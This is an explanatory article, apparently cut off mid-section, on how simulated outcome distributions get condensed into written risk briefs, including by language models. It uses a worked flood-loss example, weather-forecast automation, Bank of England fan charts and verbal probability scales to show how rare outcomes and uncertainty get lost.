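# How language models turn simulated outcome distributions into written risk briefs

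## From simulation runs to a written brief

Planners who deal with floods, storms, epidemics or wars often run a simulation many times. Each *run* gives one possible outcome, and the *outcome distribution* shows how often each outcome occurred across all the runs. Decision-makers rarely look at this distribution and instead read a *brief*, a short prose account of it. In some systems, a large language model now writes the first draft of the brief or the whole text.

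A brief can't include everything in a simulated distribution, so a language model has to leave some of it out. The model may omit rare outcomes, make the most frequent outcome look more probable than it is, or express more confidence than the simulation supports. Few studies examine finished briefs. Most cover a single step between the simulation runs and the decision, so their results may not hold for the whole process.

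### What a simulation produces

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, the analyst gives each uncertain input, such as next year's rainfall or the strength of a levee, a range of possible values. The computer draws one value for each input at random, calculates the consequences, records the result and starts again. After enough repetitions, the share of runs that end in a given result is an estimate of that result's probability, and its accuracy depends on the model. Weather services do much the same with a *forecast ensemble*, a set of runs that start from slightly different conditions. One run is not enough. *The Early Years* (Dallavalle, 2015), a history of US forecast automation, describes how in the 1960s the model might predict rain, but the forecaster had no idea how much confidence to place in the prediction.

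Suppose a river town simulates next year's flood losses 1,000 times and gets these results:

| Loss ($ million) | Runs | Share of runs at or below this loss | Contribution to the mean ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 620 | 62.0% | 1.24 |
| 10 | 250 | 87.0% | 2.50 |
| 40 | 100 | 97.0% | 4.00 |
| 200 | 25 | 99.5% | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100.0% | 5.00 |

The *mode*, or modal outcome, is the most frequent result, which here is $2 million. The *median*, the middle value when the runs are sorted by loss, is also $2 million. The *mean*, the sum of all losses divided by the number of runs, is $17.74 million. No run produced a loss of that size, and 870 of the 1,000 runs produced a smaller one.

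A *quantile* is the value that a given share of outcomes fall at or below. The 95% quantile, or p95, is $40 million, because 97% of the runs cost $40 million or less while only 87% cost $10 million or less. By the same reasoning, p99 is $200 million. The *tail* is the rare outcomes at one end of the distribution, here the 30 runs that cost $200 million or more. These are 3% of the runs and account for $10 million of the $17.74 million mean.

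*Expected shortfall* is the average outcome in the worst *x*% of runs, for a stated *x*. The worst 5% of 1,000 runs is 50 runs: the five at $1,000 million, the 25 at $200 million, and 20 of those at $40 million. Their average is (5 × 1,000 + 25 × 200 + 20 × 40) / 50, or $216 million.

The simulation puts the *likelihood* of a $1 billion loss at 0.5%, because 5 of its 1,000 runs produced a loss that large. The *uncertainty about the probability* is separate and describes how far off that estimate could be. Even if the model is exactly right, the 95% interval for the underlying probability runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. More runs would narrow that interval but would not correct errors in the model.

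Real simulation output is harder to read through than a list of 1,000 losses. Kleiman, Frank and colleagues at the consultancy PwC point out in *Simulation Agent* (2025) that one simulated year in hourly steps already yields tens of thousands of data points, and that Monte Carlo analysis multiplies the volume. According to *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), a paper on scoring forecasts, even 50 weather forecasts are too many for a human forecaster to synthesise at once, so forecasters apply thresholds or group similar runs. The people who use simulations don't want the raw output either. In *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations* (2025), Giabbanelli and Agrawal cite earlier research in which participants didn't want to search tables of results or watch the model running.

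### Four steps, and three ways to go wrong

Four steps lie between the runs and the decision:

1. Choosing numbers. A person or a program reduces the 1,000 losses to a few figures, perhaps the mean and p95.
2. Choosing words. The writer turns the figures into prose and decides whether a 3% chance becomes "3%", "about 1 in 33" or "unlikely".
3. Rewriting. Someone shortens the text, or a language model summarizes it for a more senior reader.
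4. Reading. The decision-maker forms a belief about next year's losses, which may differ from what the writer meant.

The order of the steps matters because a later step can seldom restore what an earlier one removed. An editor who receives only the mean, for example, cannot restore the $1 billion runs. Some information can be lost before the first step. Giabbanelli and Agrawal mention excluding infrequent events as one way modellers simplify a simulation to make it understandable. They also note that readers who lack information may judge an event more or less likely depending on whether they want it to happen.

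*Tail omission* is when a brief leaves out rare outcomes that matter to the decision. A faulty brief of the flood runs might read, "Flood losses next year will probably be about $2 million, and a bad year could cost $40 million." Both figures come from the simulation. A town with $50 million in reserve would conclude that it can pay for a bad year, but losses exceed its reserve in 30 of the runs. The definition refers to the decision because the same sentence might do no harm to a town whose insurer covers everything above $40 million.

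*Modal overstatement* means presenting the most frequent outcome as more probable or more representative than it is. An example is the sentence "Next year will very likely be a normal year, with flood losses of $2 million." The loss was higher than that in 380 of the 1,000 runs, and the mean loss is almost nine times $2 million.

*False certainty* is wording that expresses more confidence than the runs or the source text support, such as "The simulation shows that next year's loss cannot exceed $1 billion." None of the 1,000 runs exceeded that amount, but this result is compatible with a probability of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The simulation may also lack the mechanism that would produce a worse flood.

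The three errors can occur together, as in "Next year's flood loss will be $2 million." A brief can also err in the opposite direction, for instance by opening with the $1 billion loss and never giving its frequency.

### Forecasts by rule and template

Computers were turning forecasts into prose long before language models. In 1970 Bob Glahn, a meteorologist at the US National Weather Service, published examples of computer-worded forecasts. According to Dallavalle, his program took statistical forecasts of temperature, wind, cloud and rain, ranked them by importance, assembled a message from about 80 stock phrases and sentences, and added punctuation. It covered four cities and one forecast period, "today". Glahn expected forecasters to issue the routine texts verbatim and save their time for difficult weather. Many forecasters saw writing the forecast as the conclusion of their job and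 found the idea threatening. By October 1975 experimental computer-worded texts were available for 20 US cities, according to NOAA's *Computer-Worded Forecasts* (1975).

These systems did pass probabilities on. Ruth and Peroutka's *The Interactive Computer Worded Forecast* describes a later version that forecast offices began using in 1986. Every mention of rain or snow in its database carried one of five qualifiers: slight chance, chance, likely, occasional or definite. A sample forecast has showers and thunderstorms "likely" in the morning and ends with "CHANCE OF RAIN 80 PERCENT", so the public got the probability both in words and as a number. The program also simplified the data by averaging temperatures and winds over a forecast zone, and where some points in the zone had rain and others drizzle, it picked one. But anyone could look up the rule that turned a number into a phrase.

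An explicit rule can still leave out the tail of a distribution. In 1964, Glahn published tests of methods for forecasting ceiling height, the height of the cloud base, which matters to aircraft mainly when it is low. One method gave a probability for each category of height, and he took the most probable category as the forecast. On the test data, this rule never forecast the lowest category. Low ceilings are rare, so even when their probability is well above normal, another category is usually more probable. Glahn commented that if low ceilings matter more, the rule for choosing should give them more weight, and his laboratory later adjusted its rules until they forecast each category about as often as it occurred. The 1964 rule returns $2 million when applied to the flood runs, and would return the same figure even if the worst five runs cost $100 billion each.

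### What language models receive, and what they pass on

Neil Gordon, who had managed forecasting at New Zealand's weather service, was early to replace the templates with a language model. *Automated Text Weather Forecasts and Large Language Models* (Gordon, 2024) describes his system, which is built on OpenAI's GPT-4. An ordinary program fetches hourly forecasts, rounds the values and computes the daily highs, lows and rainfall totals, because GPT-4 was then bad at arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The model then writes a short text for the public. Each hourly line it receives can include a probability of rain, but Gordon's prompt contains the instruction "Rarely mention precipitation probabilities". The probabilities are included for background and for follow-up questions.

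So the writer receives the probability but, by design, mostly leaves it out of the text. That may suit a reader who wants to know whether to take a coat, but it could also hide inconsistencies in the input. For 6 pm and 7 pm, Gordon's own sample data list light rain showers, at 0.4 and 0.7 millimetres an hour, next to a rain probability of 0%. A text that follows the prompt will presumably report evening showers without telling the reader that the inputs disagreed.

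Gordon also tried to give the model a whole ensemble of 31 runs, but it exceeded GPT-4's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The limit was then 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Later models accept far more, but his two workarounds are still obvious options. One was to pass on only the 10% and 90% quantiles of temperature and rainfall. For the flood runs, those quantiles would be $2 million and $40 million. The other was to thin the ensemble to seven runs by keeping the main run, deleting the three most similar to it, picking another at random, deleting its three nearest neighbours, and so on. If only one of the 31 runs contains an extreme storm, thinning either removes the storm from the model's input or makes a 1-in-31 outcome appear as 1 in 7, unless the input includes how many runs each remaining one represents.

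A version of Gordon's writer is in public use. In September 2025, *Weather forecasts using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*, from the New Zealand company MetOcean, announced that the site Weathermap had begun publishing fully automated forecasts for today and tomorrow at six places, including Auckland and Wellington. The prompt may have changed since Gordon's talk. When a place lies inside an official watch or warning area, the text refers to the warning, so coverage of the most dangerous weather, in the tail of the distribution, does not depend on the language model identifying it in the hourly data.

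Britain's Met Office has been more cautious. In a six-week trial with Amazon Web Services, models drafted the Shipping Forecast, a terse, strictly formatted bulletin for sailors, from gridded weather data. A model given the data as text matched human forecasters' exact words 62% of the time, and one given the data as video matched them 52% of the time. The Met Office currently has no plans to use either for the real bulletin. Matching forecasters' words is a sensible test for such a rigid format, but forecasters have already chosen what to include from the data, so a model that matches them perfectly conveys no more of the distribution than they did. Practical Boat Owner reports on another Met Office prototype, which starts from probabilistic data and produced first drafts as accurate as the forecasters' texts in trials. That accuracy doesn't show how much of the probability information the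 drafts kept. Some research prototypes don't use ensemble information yet; *Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (2025), which presents a report-writing agent, lists it as a future addition.

Outside weather, the language model often has less material to work from. One example is *agent-based models*, which simulate many individuals and how they affect one another. Giabbanelli and Agrawal trace their use with language models in health from 2022, when GPT-3 produced isolated sentences explaining models of obesity and suicide, to recent work that tells the life story of one simulated person, including where they lived, how they coped with stress and what treatment they got. Readers in a study found these stories immersive. But each story is a single draw from the simulated population, so readers can't tell from it whether that life was common or one in a thousand.

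Using language models to interpret simulation results was still rare in early 2025. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) reviews 22 studies. Twenty used language models inside the simulation, mostly as the simulated individuals, and only one was mainly about interpreting results. The review's list of possible pitfalls includes oversimplified results and patterns that do not exist. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that a generated narrative may stress patterns without statistical support or assert causes that the simulation does not contain. They still consider this use comparatively low-risk, because the simulation produces the numbers and someone can check the text against them. Both works argue from how language models generally behave, and neither measured how often these errors occur in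 reports on simulations.

Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, built a system that writes five kinds of report on military exercises. Two are based on a single run. A single run of the flood simulation would show a loss of $40 million or less 97% of the time, so a report on it could be accurate and still omit the larger losses in the tail. Another kind of report combines several runs of the same scenario. The model summarizes each run, tabulates the results, and gives average hit rates and the number of runs in which each side achieved its goal.

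That count is a frequency, so some of the distribution does reach the reader here, but it is a rough estimate because Zhang and Li had only ten runs per scenario. If a side succeeds in seven of ten, the underlying chance of success could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, and a disaster with a 5% chance per run has a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. A brief that turned "seven of ten" into "a 70% chance of success" would already overstate the certainty. The evaluation could easily miss this, because three people and three language models scored the reports for accuracy of the analysis, completeness, practicality and layout, but not for their treatment of uncertainty. With the largest model, the human scorers gave the multi-run reports 7.8 out of 10, against 6.0 when the same model worked without the step-by-step method.

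Language models can also help set up military simulations. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* connects them to AFSIM, an established military simulation framework, both to set up scenarios and to support analysis after a game. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a commander describes in plain English what to simulate and the model produces the inputs in minutes instead of months, although it can hallucinate. An error in the inputs would come before any of the four steps, so the runs would simulate a situation the commander had not asked about, and even an accurate brief of them would not help.

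The agent that Kleiman and colleagues built at PwC lets a user ask a question in ordinary language. The model (GPT-4o in the first version) then changes the input files, runs the simulation and interprets the output. Software first condenses the raw results into a structured summary of key performance indicators and "other useful post-processed metrics", because the team found that giving the model the raw results was ineffective, due to their volume and lack of context. The team also gives the model the meaning of each data field and the main causal loops in the simulation, which normally only the developers know. This information should help the model explain why a result came about, but it is less useful for judging how probable the result was. The team mentions no quantiles or probabilities in its description of the summaries.

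A developer could add them. But Kleiman and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's tools query the output only in predefined ways, so whoever writes those tools decides in advance which parts of the distribution the model can access. If the flood simulation sat behind such an agent and the summary held only the mean loss, a mayor who asked about the worst years could get a guess or an admission that the answer isn't available, even though the five $1 billion runs would still be in the files.

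## Choosing which numbers the brief keeps

The choice of summary figures limits what the brief can contain. Sometimes a programmer chooses them in advance, as with the PwC agent, and sometimes the language model chooses them while drafting, but the arithmetic is the same. Most of the evidence on this first step comes from that arithmetic and from institutions that publish forecasts, not from tests of language models.

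### What each summary leaves out

These are the usual candidates, applied to the flood runs:

| Summary | Value | What a reader of this figure alone can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | $2 million | That 38% of runs cost more |
| Mean | $17.74 million | That most years cost far less and a few cost far more |
| Central 90% interval | $2 million to $40 million | That 30 runs cost $200 million or more |
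| Chance of exceeding the $50 million reserve | 3% | Whether the shortfall would be $150 million or $950 million |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $216 million | What an ordinary year costs |
| Three scenarios: normal, bad, extreme | $2 million, $40 million, $1 billion | How often each occurs |

One way to compare the figures is to make the disaster worse and see which ones change. If the five worst runs cost $2 billion each instead of $1 billion, the mean rises to $22.74 million and the expected shortfall to $316 million, but the mode, the interval and the 3% stay the same.

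The interval is probably the most misleading of these, because it looks like a full account of the risk. It runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. No run cost less than $2 million, so the interval excludes nothing at the low end, and the "90%" interval covers 97% of the runs. The 3% it excludes contribute 56% of the expected loss. Widening the interval to the central 99% helps only partly, because it ends at $200 million and still excludes the five worst runs, which contribute 28% of the expected loss.

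The mean does reflect the disaster, but a town that lost exactly $17.74 million every year would have the same mean and face very different risks. An insurer covering hundreds of flood-prone towns can base its premiums on the mean, provided they don't all flood at once, but the mean is of little use to one town planning for a single year.

The probability that losses exceed a threshold depends on which threshold the writer picks. It is 3% at $50 million and 13% at $30 million. The town's reserve is a good threshold because the decision depends on it. Adding the average loss in the runs that exceed the reserve, $333 million, would supply most of the information that the 3% leaves out.

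Expected shortfall also depends on a free choice of how many of the worst runs to average. Of the 50 runs behind the $216 million, 20 cost only $40 million, which the town could pay. Averaging only the worst 1% of runs gives $600 million. An expected shortfall is therefore close to meaningless unless the brief states the share of runs it covers.

### Averages that match no run

The flood losses have a single peak at $2 million. Many simulations produce two peaks, often because something either breaks or doesn't. Suppose a levee holds in 500 runs, with a loss of $2 million in each, and fails in the other 500, with a loss of $200 million in each. The mean loss is $101 million, which doesn't occur in any run.

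Other summary statistics also fail here. The central 90% interval runs from $2 million to $200 million, but no run landed in most of that range. The mode is unstable because it is $2 million if the levee holds in 510 runs, but $200 million if the levee fails in 11 of those. A faithful summary must include both outcomes and the frequency of each. A language model can write that summary only if it receives the counts, because a distribution with one peak in the middle can have the same mean and standard deviation.

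Averaging weather forecasts can hide a heavy storm. If each of ten runs predicts 50 millimetres of rain in a different one of ten neighbouring districts and none in the other nine, the *ensemble mean*, the average of the runs at each place, is 5 millimetres in every district. The averaged map shows light rain everywhere, although every run contained a heavy storm, and a language model writing from that map would presumably forecast light rain. It would be more useful to tell residents that their district has a 10% chance of 50 millimetres, and to tell whoever sends out the pumps that one of the ten districts will almost certainly get that much.

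Machine-learning weather models can blur their forecasts for a related reason. If training minimizes the average squared error, the best single forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. *HRRRCast* (Abdi, Jankov and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that instead generates several possible forecasts for the United States, which kept sharper spatial detail than the single-forecast baselines. But averaging those forecasts before passing them to a language model removes that detail again.

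### Why one story feels too probable

A brief can avoid averaging by using named scenarios. For example, it could follow a single run in which a wet March saturates the ground, a pump fails overnight, the levee gives way and the town loses $200 million. Readers can picture this and plan for it, but added detail can also make an event seem more probable, even though it can only make the event less probable.

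Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People who make it break the rule that the probability of two things happening together can't exceed the probability of either one. In one problem, some participants estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood that year. The second group gave higher estimates, although the first event includes floods from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern among professional forecasters, who gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in US-Soviet relations than to a break for any reason.

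The earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine by giving it a cause, and a fluent scenario in a brief does the same. Suppose that 4 of the 30 worst flood runs involve both a wet March and a failed pump. That story has a probability of 0.4%, compared with 3% for a loss of $200 million or more. A reader who remembers the story may spend the budget on pumps and forget the other 26 runs. A detailed account of a quiet spring could cause a similar error by making the mode, a $2 million year, feel more probable than 62%.

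These experiments tested how people judge descriptions, so they apply to people reading the brief. The writer decides whether those readers get a story, a frequency or both. Giving both is easy with a simulation, because a program can count the runs that match the story.

### Fan charts and scenarios at the Bank of England

Central banks have had to choose in public which numbers to keep. The Bank of England has published *fan charts* in roughly their present form since February 1996. A fan chart shows a central path for inflation or growth, surrounded by shaded bands that widen into the future. Each band has a stated probability of containing the outcome.

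In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank of England eliminate its fan charts and publish selected scenarios alongside its central forecast (Bernanke 2024, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*). He thought the fan charts had weak conceptual foundations, added little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little attention from the public. The Bank said it would accept all twelve of the review's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

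In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from economists who follow the Bank, many of whom had mixed feelings about losing the charts. Barwell made the most basic objection in his own essay. He argued that interest rates should depend on the probability-weighted average of all outcomes, and that scenarios can illustrate the risks around the most likely outcome but aren't enough to calculate that average. Likewise, no one can work out the flood town's average loss of $17.74 million from losses of $2 million, $40 million and $1 billion without knowing how often each occurs.

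David Aikman questioned how forecasters could be held accountable for scenarios. Anyone can check over the years whether inflation fell inside each band of a fan chart as often as it should have, but it isn't clear what the equivalent check would be for a scenario. Bernanke had complained that the fan charts were ad hoc. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee that sets interest rates, replied that choosing among scenarios is even more ad hoc because there are so many possible ones. He also expected the public to focus on the middle scenario, just as it had ignored the fan and looked at the central line. In the flood example, the middle scenario costs $40 million, and only 3% of runs cost more than that.

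Kate Barker, another former committee member, partly defended scenarios and thought the existing charts had probably outlived their time. Scenarios can separate the uncertainties that a fan chart combines. Barker also recalled that the committee widened the fan during the financial crisis but never found the right moment to call the outlook less uncertain than usual. In the same Aikman and Barwell collection, Michael Grady proposed that staff attach probabilities to the scenarios, which would answer much of Barwell's objection.

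In April 2026, when war in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to forecast, the Bank went further than Bernanke had suggested and published three scenarios with no central forecast. Taylor (2026), a serving committee member, argued in the speech *Central reservations* that scenarios can't provide a baseline probability distribution, and that the uncertainty remains even if the Bank stops publishing a fan chart.

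Taylor's speech also shows how much a small set of scenarios can leave out. The scenarios varied the path of energy prices and how strongly wages and other prices would respond. Each had three settings, and the Bank had published three of the nine combinations: mild with mild, medium with medium, and severe with severe. Bank staff had used option prices to place the severe energy path at roughly the 95th percentile. The other two paths were much nearer the middle of the distribution, so the three were very unevenly spaced. Taylor plotted all nine combinations and found that the unpublished ones made little difference in the first year and more in the second and third.

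According to Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy* (2026), the Bank's chief economist, Huw Pill, complained instead that scenarios encouraged each committee member to seek their own at the expense of a collective view.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026) now combines a central projection, fan charts around it and two scenarios. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% in a scenario with higher energy prices and 3.6% in one with weaker demand. The scenarios make the risk at that date look lopsided towards higher inflation, but the fan doesn't show this because the committee no longer adjusts the fan's skew to reflect judgments about risk. The Bank gives no probability for either scenario.

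The fan's width is based on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, excluding those made during the pandemic, which the Bank considers exceptional. The Bank expects inflation to fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100 and leaves the area outside it unshaded. Excluding the pandemic is defensible if the aim is to describe ordinary times, but it removes the worst errors from the sample. A brief that repeated "90%" without mentioning the exclusion would overstate the forecast's certainty.

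*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated and the GDP fans less so. *Quantile regressions*, which estimate each quantile directly from past data, did better in some respects, especially in the tails. These results support improving the fans more than abolishing them.

A flood modeller can count how many runs produce each scenario, so every scenario in the brief can have a frequency, and the frequencies can add up to 100%. The Bank can't do this for its adverse scenario because it built its fan chart from past forecast errors and its scenarios from separate assumptions.

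### When the model sees only part of the output

That advantage disappears if the language model doesn't get all the runs. A single run with hourly rainfall and river levels can fill thousands of tokens, so a developer may put only a sample of the runs in the prompt and let the model summarize it.

If the prompt contains 100 of the 1,000 flood runs, chosen at random, each $1 billion run has a 90% chance of being left out. The chance that all five are missing is about 0.9⁵, or 59%, so more often than not the model could accurately report that the worst loss in its data was $200 million or less. About 4% of the time, all 30 runs of $200 million or more are missing, and the worst loss in the prompt is $40 million.

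A sample of 100 runs misstates the frequency of the $1 billion loss even if it includes one of the five. Five runs in 1,000 correspond to half a run in 100, so the sample contains either no such run or at least one, which is 1% of the sample and twice the proper share. The mean averages $12.8 million in samples with no $1 billion run and about $22.7 million in samples with one. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such run, the developer would need to pass on about 450 of the 1,000.

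A non-random sample can be more misleading than a random one. If a tool returns the first 100 rows of a file sorted by loss, every row shows a $2 million loss. It is safer to compute the summary figures from all the runs first and use the sample only for illustrations.

### How well 1,000 runs measure the tail

Even a program that counts every run finds only five $1 billion losses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from once in 86 years to once in roughly 600 years.

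This uncertainty also affects the summaries that depend on the tail. If the simulation had produced two $1 billion runs instead of five, with the $200 million runs unchanged, the expected shortfall would be $158 million, and with twelve it would be $350 million. The mean would range from about $15 million to $25 million. The mode and the central 90% interval would stay the same, so a writer who prefers stable numbers will tend to pick the ones that don't reflect the disaster. A better response is to keep the expected shortfall, round it to "about $200 million" and mention that it depends heavily on five runs.

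More runs improve the estimate of a rare outcome's frequency, but slowly. Estimating it to within about 20% takes around 100 occurrences, which means 20,000 runs if the outcome occurs in 0.5% of them.

### Risks that no run contains

Running a simulation more times will not reveal a risk that it leaves out. If the flood model assumes that a dam upstream always holds, no run includes a dam failure, so every summary in the table omits it too. The Bank's forecasts had a similar gap. In 2021 they took the future path of energy prices as an input, and inflation at its late-2022 peak was far above the forecast. According to Taylor, Bank staff later ran the actual prices through the 2021 models, and energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, together with other global factors, explained much of the forecast error.

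Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, turns this into a general objection to error bars. The probability attached to an interval depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and nobody can quantify the uncertainty in those decisions either. Recht writes that a good engineer just doubles the error bars. But doubling the width of the flood brief's $2 million to $40 million interval around its midpoint gives a range from minus $17 million to $59 million, which includes impossible negative losses and still excludes all 30 of the worst runs. Recht would rather forecasters discuss what could make the forecast wrong and how to recover if it is.

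Recht was responding to the economist Charles Manski, who wants officials to stop publishing forecasts without stating their uncertainty. Manski suggested that the US Congressional Budget Office report its 10% and 90% quantiles or a fan chart like the Bank of England's. This is a good argument for keeping the numbers, because readers who aren't given an interval usually get a single figure and have even less idea of the risk. Intervals can also account for some errors in the model. An interval built from past forecast errors, like the Bank's, reflects whatever went wrong in the past, including bad assumptions, but one built only from simulation runs doesn't. Even past errors can't cover a failure that hasn't happened yet or that the forecaster has excluded as exceptional. Recht's objection is therefore a strong reason to add a list of what the simulation holds fixed, but not to withhold the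 3%.

A more radical proposal would put the missing knowledge into the forecast itself. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* starts from two forecasts of 50:50, one for a coin after 100 flips and one for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. The probabilities are identical, although the second rests on almost no evidence. The paper instead gives each outcome a *possibility* between 0 and 1, meaning how compatible it is with the evidence. Possibilities don't have to add up to 1. If even the best-supported outcome gets less than 1, the shortfall is the forecast's *ignorance*:

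ignorance = 1 − (highest possibility)

In a worked example with six categories of storm risk, the possibilities are 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The highest is 0.6, so ignorance, the shortfall from 1, is 0.4. To turn these into probabilities, the method sets aside 40% for "unsure" and divides the other 60% in proportion to the possibilities. The leading category gets 26.7%. Ordinary rescaling would have given it 44.4% and left out the forecaster's uncertainty.

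A simulation produces frequencies that already add up to 1, so someone has to supply the 0.4 for ignorance from outside, and no number of runs can confirm it. The paper's demonstration can't show whether real systems would get this value right, because it uses 800 synthetic days with average ignorance set in advance. That average rises from 0.06 on quiet days to 0.52 for the most severe category, which occurs on only about six days.

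The paper converts these forecasts to probabilities and scores them by how much probability they gave to what actually happened. "Unsure" can never be what happened, so any share set aside for it worsens the score. In the example, a forecaster who reported no ignorance would have 44.4% on the leading category instead of 26.7%, and would score better whichever of the possible categories occurred. Anyone ranked on that score alone therefore has a reason to hide their doubts. The paper also reports ignorance separately in a five-number scorecard, but leaves open whether honest reporting would earn the best result there.

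For a brief, the useful part of the proposal is separating simulated results from the assumptions behind them, which doesn't require a new number. The brief can report that the town's losses exceeded its reserve in 3% of runs and that every run assumed the dam would hold.

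## Putting probability and uncertainty into words

After choosing the figures, a writer has to put them into words. The 3% chance that next year's losses exceed the flood town's reserve can become "very unlikely", "a small chance" or "possible", and readers take these phrases to mean different things. There is more direct evidence about wording than about the choice of figures, because psychologists have measured such differences for decades and several groups have recently tested language models in similar ways. However, the tests cover single words and sentences, not whole briefs.

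### From "serious possibility" to official scales

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

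Kent's essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes his attempt to solve the problem with a table. He and a colleague first attached odds to 11 phrases, decided that the distinctions were too sharp for the evidence they worked with, and started again from the numbers. They ended up with five bands:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
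- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" and wanted readers to understand that an unlikely event still had about one chance in four of happening. He reserved the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, resisted, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent gave up on getting the table into every estimate. But Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that showed the problem was real, with general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other terms.

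Two organizations later made such tables official. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, set out its scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), also known as ICD 203. It gives them the terms below and a parallel row of synonyms, such as "remote" and "probable". The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

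| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

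The two scales use quite different terms for the flood results. A loss above the reserve (3%) is "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale and has "almost no chance" under ICD 203. The $2 million loss (62%) is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale and "likely" under ICD 203. ICD 203 has no term for the $1 billion loss (0.5%) because its lowest band starts at 1%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so "unlikely" is technically correct for both a 30% chance and a 0.5% chance. A prompt that tells a language model to use "standard probability language" without naming a scale therefore doesn't settle which term the model should use for a given probability.

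Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution or a numerical range to the words alone when there is enough information. They also encourage authors to report the tails, because improbable outcomes can have large impacts. By that standard, a brief based on 1,000 simulation runs should give the 3% figure.

### What readers think the words mean

An official definition only helps if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the authors meant, along with the lowest and highest values they thought possible. Only 6% of the ranges given for the four main terms ("very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") fell entirely inside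 the IPCC's range among people without the official table of definitions, compared with 13.5% among people who could open the table with one click.

Participants misread "very unlikely" especially often. It officially means 10% or less, but about half the participants in both groups gave a range entirely above 10%. The share would probably be lower in ordinary prose, because three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, as in "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". Budescu and colleagues had reworded some sentences to get enough negative terms.

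For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues collected 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. FERN's news item *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reported that 27% of people read the words as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they also got the numbers. The IPCC's scale is part of the problem. Budescu found that in daily life people use "very likely" and "very unlikely" for much wider ranges than the top and bottom tenths the IPCC assigns them.

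So "very unlikely" would probably make the flood town's 3% sound larger than it is. This is the reverse of tail omission, but the reader still wouldn't be well informed, because the same phrase would also cover the 0.5% chance of a $1 billion loss.

### What "unlikely" brings to mind

Two phrases can convey nearly the same probability and still lead readers to focus on different reasons. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants in total. In one of them, 481 UK residents saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. But when participants had to pick a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why it wouldn't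 happen, such as the distance to the river, compared with 20% of the "small possibility" group.

The same participants saw a graph showing how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, then completed a statement about the rise by choosing an amount. In the "unlikely" group, 60% picked an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% in the "small possibility" group. People who answered every comprehension question correctly picked such amounts just as often, so misreading the graph doesn't explain this.

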